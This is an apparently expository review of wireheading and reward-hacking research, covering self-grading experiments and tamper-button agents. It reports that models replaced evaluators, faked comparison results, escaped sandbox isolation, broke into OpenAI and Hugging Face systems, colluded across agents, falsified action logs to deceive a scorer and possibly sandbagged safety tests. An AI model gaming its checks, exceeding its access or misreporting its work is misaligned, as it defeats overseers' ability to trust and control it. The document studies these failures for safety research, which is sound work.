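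Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made tampering much easier. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. Training lasted 500 rounds, and the researchers compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model answered and received a reward based on an external measure of accuracy.
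- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. On film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 with self-grading and close to zero or negative without it.

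For summaries, the difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence of learned tampering than the full 0.92. The researchers measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can use different words and get a low ROUGE score, so a grade well above this score is not necessarily dishonest.

Llama's accuracy on summaries ended at about 0.05 in the selfgrade condition, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. The learning rule can explain this without assuming that the model decided to neglect the task. After each round, the rule strengthens the answer and the grade together if the reward was above its recent average. When the grade is the reward, a high grade strengthens whatever summary came before it, so accuracy can drift because nothing in the reward favours good summaries. Mistral kept an accuracy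 of 0.75 on arithmetic even though it inflated its grades.

Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is optimal under three conditions: the tampering action always gives the maximum reward of 1, it is always available, and no honest action has an expected reward above some limit r below 1. At any step, tampering is then better than an honest action by at least 1 − r, even if the agent acts optimally afterwards. For instance, if honest actions have an expected reward of at most 0.7, tampering is better by at least 0.3. The selfgrade condition fits this description, because the model can always write down the highest grade.

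The prompt asked for a grade every time, so the models did not have to search for a way to tamper. Training still had to teach them that high grades increase their reward, or at least reinforce the high grades they gave. A model that assesses its own answer uses a kind of self-model, but inflating the grade does not require an accurate assessment, since a model that always writes 1 gets the full reward without considering its answer.

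### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 gridworlds into text. They first tested four models without any training on these worlds. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but did not explain the goal or the reward. The scores for the tomato garden were as follows:

| Model | Tomatoes that looked watered (reward) | Tomatoes really watered (hidden score) |
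|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. They estimate the highest possible reward at about 55, based on the original world. Episodes there could last twice as long, but even half of 55 would be twice what GPT-5-mini received, so the models probably did not spend most of their time under the bucket. Nobody had told the models what earned reward, so some may have walked into the bucket without knowing its effect.

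In another of these worlds, which has an off switch, a good agent accepts interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's very high score there was misleading, because its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that it had picked up the object.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The four worlds they used did not include the tomato garden, so these runs test reward hacking but not wireheading. In one world, a boat gets a reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can keep collecting rewards by moving back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with a reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero, because they completed no laps. Before training, the same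 models scored low on both measures, so training produced the behaviour.

The models found the back-and-forth movement immediately and never tried a full lap. In another environment, a model prompted to explore still settled on a shortcut, only later. These results support one part of Turner's argument, that learning strengthens what an agent already does. They also mean that a model competent enough to find one well-rewarded habit quickly may never discover a better one, whether that is the intended task or more elaborate tampering.

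*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a setting closer to the reward register. A language model writes code, an evaluation program runs the code, and the result determines the model's reward. The researchers gave the model write access to the evaluation program, so the model could replace the tests with ones its code would always pass. Doing so is wireheading in the strict sense, and it requires only the ability to edit a file, not a self-model. The researchers provided this access to reproduce the behaviour on demand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models would find such access themselves.

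### Tampering that is worse than the task

In REALab and the selfgrade condition, tampering brought more reward than honest work. Metoyer designed an experiment in which tampering brings less, provided the agent can learn the task. He trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/640. The shortest solution usually takes about 17 steps and earns about 0.98.

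The agent also has three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, rises slowly over time and falls when the agent does the corresponding thing. Metoyer adds up the squares of the three levels and calls the total the drive, which starts at 0.75. At every step, the agent earns the amount by which its drive has fallen, or loses the amount by which it has risen. For example, picking up the key on the first step would reduce one need from 0.5 to zero and earn about 0.25.

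Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so their sum cannot exceed 0.75, whatever the agent does. One might expect this limit to keep the agent from exploiting the reward.

For the tampering condition, Metoyer let one of the agent's seven actions reset all three needs to zero. Pressing this "button" on the first step earns the full 0.75. Later presses only recover what the agent has lost as its needs grew back. An agent that presses once and then reaches the goal in 17 steps earns about 1.7 before discounting, whereas an agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75, so the best policy still completes the task. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a route to the goal worth at least 1.46 after discounting.

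PPO did not learn this policy. With the button, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. The trained agents earned a discounted total of about 0.7, less than half of what a good route would have earned.

Metoyer cautions against summarising this as "PPO learns to tamper". The agents never learned the task and their policies stayed close to random, although they did adjust how often they pressed the button in response to the reward. A fully random policy would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when needs grew faster.

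One possible reason is that pressing the button nearly eliminates the rewards that would have guided the agent to the key and the door. An agent acting at random presses it about once every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, a need then rises only to about 0.04 between presses, and picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002 instead of 0.25. But this can't be the whole explanation, because under the same settings, agents with no reward for their needs at all solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the button solved it in only 1 of 20.

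A small price for each press changed the outcome:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Before the experiment, Metoyer predicted that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 per press, but they did not. On a simplified version of the grid, pressing the button is no longer optimal once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. The agents' behaviour changed between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, but he did not test any values in between.

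*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar failure with an auxiliary reward found by a search procedure. Adding a free reset action reduced solved runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20, and the average success rate over training from 0.829 to 0.136. The agents typically pressed the reset 46 to 48 times per episode. The paper treats these counts as weak evidence of wireheading, because an agent that fails the task has long episodes and will press any button many times.

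In both experiments, the agent learned from reward and found the button without a demonstration. Metoyer's agents could see the current levels of their needs, but they did not have to predict their own decisions. Gao had predicted that algorithms powerful enough to find the highest reward would tamper with it, whereas these agents learned a policy that scored poorly even on the reward they were trained on.

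### How close the tampering was

The experiments differ in what tampering requires of the agent, and this affects how soon a learner will first try it.

| Experiment | What tampering requires | How the agent came to it | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majha and colleagues | walking to a tile | planning with a model that included the tile | tampered if the horizon was long enough |
| Leike and colleagues, tomato garden | walking to a bucket | trial and error | tampered |
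| Kumar and colleagues, reward agent | walking to a block and carrying it | trial and error | tampered |
| Uesato and colleagues, decoupled agents | the same | trial and error | did not tamper |
| Africa and Ting, selfgrade condition | writing a high grade | the prompt asked for a grade | inflated its grades |
| Metoyer | one action out of seven | trial and error | pressed the button and rarely solved the task |

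An agent acting at random in Metoyer's first task presses the button about 91 times in an episode of 640 steps. The cleaning robot that needs four unlikely actions to reach its register would succeed once in 160,000 episodes. Agents can learn to tamper when tampering is as easy to reach as it was in these experiments. But the designers chose how easy to make it, so we can't assume the same success rates for a robot whose register is behind a locked panel, or for a language model that would first have to break into another computer. Estimating those rates would require experiments that vary how hard tampering is to reach and record how long the first success takes.

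An agent's tampering does not show that the optimal policy tampers. For the selfgrade condition, a separate proof establishes that the optimal policy does tamper. In Metoyer's task, the optimal policy presses the button once or twice and then walks to the goal. Almost none of the trained agents learned to do this.

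## Reports of systems in use interfering with their scoring

In the experiments described so far, the designers created the opportunity to tamper and decided how easy it was to reach. Developers and independent testers have also caught frontier models, the most capable of their time, interfering with scoring in tests meant to measure something else. They call all such interference "reward hacking" or "cheating", but only some of it is wireheading.

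Wireheading means altering the scorer itself. A model that exploits a flawed test, like a robot that vacuums up the same dust twice, is not wireheading, because the scorer still works as built.

A model that interferes with its score changes its own reward only if the score is used to train it. In training, the false score becomes the reward, and the learning rule strengthens whatever led to it. In an evaluation, the testers record the score and the model stays the same.

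### What METR found in 2025

The main early report is METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, had tried to make its programming and research tasks robust to cheating. It still found cheating by models from several developers, including many examples from OpenAI's o3.

In one task, o3's program looked up the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the scorer from measuring the true running time. In another, o3 made every comparison with the correct answer report a match. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success. Looking up the answer exploits a flawed test, while interfering with the timing, the comparison or the evaluator alters the scorer.

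None of this affected o3's training, because METR doesn't use its scores to reward the model. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and so also cheats on similar tasks.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, which works out at about 30%. On one RE-Bench task it cheated every time. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR connected the model to them with different software.

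METR may have missed many cases. In a set of runs by an earlier model, it searched for suspicious runs both by looking for unusually high scores and by having a language model read the records. Both methods found the same two cases. The language model found two more and the score search found one more, so neither method found all five.

It isn't always clear what counts as interference. In many runs of one task, o3 tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were stored on the machine. METR counted this as reward hacking, although there were no answers to read.

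Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably judged its hacks to be what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

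By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements unreliable. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depends on how one treats the runs in which Sol tried to cheat:

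| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of these tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do, and discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

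In METR's two examples, Sol obtained information about hidden tests and extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In both cases, Sol exploited a flawed test without changing the scorer, so a record rate of cheating does not necessarily mean a record rate of wireheading. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions because of this requirement.

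### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

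Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

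Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the required data without using the specified weakness, but believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions and reject such answers. They therefore looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

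METR based this judgement partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. These figures are rough because AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check their work carefully.

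OpenAI gives a different emphasis in its August 2026 technical report, saying the agents were looking for solutions online. The two accounts are compatible because both motives were common, but they imply different kinds of attack. Stealing solutions would exploit a flawed test, whereas studying the scorer in order to deceive it is preparation for wireheading, although the break-in itself changed no score.

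Some agents went further and falsified the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of which appear to have been small trials. Like the robot that tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its camera, an agent that does this would leave the scoring rule unchanged and feed it false evidence. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only that no agent changed the log itself, even if some got false output recorded in it. METR found no general method of getting past the scorer that worked during the period it studied, which ended on July 13.

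Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that were almost certain to ruin their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training that rewarded models for working together through an official channel.

### Shortcuts that earned reward in training

OpenAI also reviewed the training of the models involved. In one case, an agent had to recreate a hidden program that it was meant to test only from outside. It gained access to the program and copied it. In another, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a certain update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time. In both cases the agent received a reward, so training could reinforce what it had done.

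These cases affected what the models learned, whereas the cheating in METR's tests did not. But as OpenAI describes them, neither agent altered the scorer. OpenAI lists manipulation of the grading system among the known forms of reward hacking, but its detailed examples from training are of other kinds. The cases therefore compare as follows:

| Case | Kind of behaviour | Did the score train the model? |
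|---|---|---|
| o3 looks up a stored answer | exploits a flawed test | no |
| o3 replaces the evaluator | alters the scorer | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol extracts hidden code | exploits a flawed test | no |
| July agents search for solutions | tries to exploit a flawed test | no, the runs were evaluations |
| July agents falsify records | tries to deceive the scorer | no, the runs were evaluations |
| Agent in training copies a hidden program | exploits a flawed test | yes |

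The cleaning robot alters the scorer that trains it when it overwrites its reward cell. No model in the table did this, but researchers have set up the situation in experiments, for example by giving a language model write access to its evaluation program.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Agents also probed the surrounding computer systems more during one of those runs. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages and getting unauthorised internet access since May, so the July agents had precedents for much of what they did. This resembles the robot that reaches its register much sooner than it would by random exploration because it earns rewards for driving to the panel and opening it.

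But a rising rate doesn't prove that the rewards caused the increase. Models become more capable during training, so they might find more flaws even if nobody rewarded them for it. Researchers could test this by training a second copy from the same starting point without rewarding the shortcuts. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

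### How often models do this

The July figures do not establish a base rate, because METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents but only 1% of 70,000. The 700 also did not decide independently, since the agents read one another's messages and over 90% of those already active on the message board joined in.

The tasks were also unusual. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also reports that models attacked surrounding systems over 100 times less often in preliminary experiments that used the software and instructions of its public products. A rate measured on unsolved tasks without those instructions is weak evidence of the rate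 in ordinary use.

Developers now publish how often models overstep their limits in tests designed to provoke it. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a new test, based on the July incident, that gives models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its assignment, which it could do without interfering with its scoring.

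A result of zero is also weaker evidence when there are fewer trials. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 300 runs. OpenAI updated some of the alignment evaluations on September 22 and added new results for Astra, according to the system card that sets out Astra's safety tests. The entry on the update does not name the evaluations, so it is unclear whether this test was among them.

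METR had warned in June that if later models showed much less bad behaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer, a publication about AI, calls Astra's result "seemingly perfect" and quotes someone who works on monitoring at OpenAI as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety-related tasks. A low rate on a test like this could mean either that the model stopped cheating or that it recognises the test.

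Instructions made a large difference to how often models from Anthropic, another developer, hacked their tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, such a prompt lowered its rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rate on those tasks was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24%). These rates don't separate exploiting a flawed test from altering the scorer.

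### Whether self-models played a part

Some of the July agents made forecasts about themselves. One considered an experiment that might reveal more about the scorer. It estimated that the method would help in less than 5% of the remaining cases and had a more than 20% chance of ruining the agent's own result, so it cancelled the experiment. This forecast is a rough self-model, but the diagonal argument does not apply to it because it predicts the agent's success rather than its next decision.

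It is harder to tell whether self-models caused the cheating. When o3 said that its plan went against the user's intentions, it showed that it could assess a plan it had already written, but not whether a similar assessment helped produce the plan. A model can copy a hidden program or replace an evaluator without predicting its own decisions. To find out whether self-prediction matters, researchers would have to change a model's ability to predict itself without changing its other skills, then compare how often it cheats.

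The July agents were also far from computing an optimal policy. OpenAI's scorer did not check the records of their actions. According to METR, they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out, but they spent days looking for a way past a check that did not exist. A better self-model would not have helped them, because they were mistaken about the scorer.
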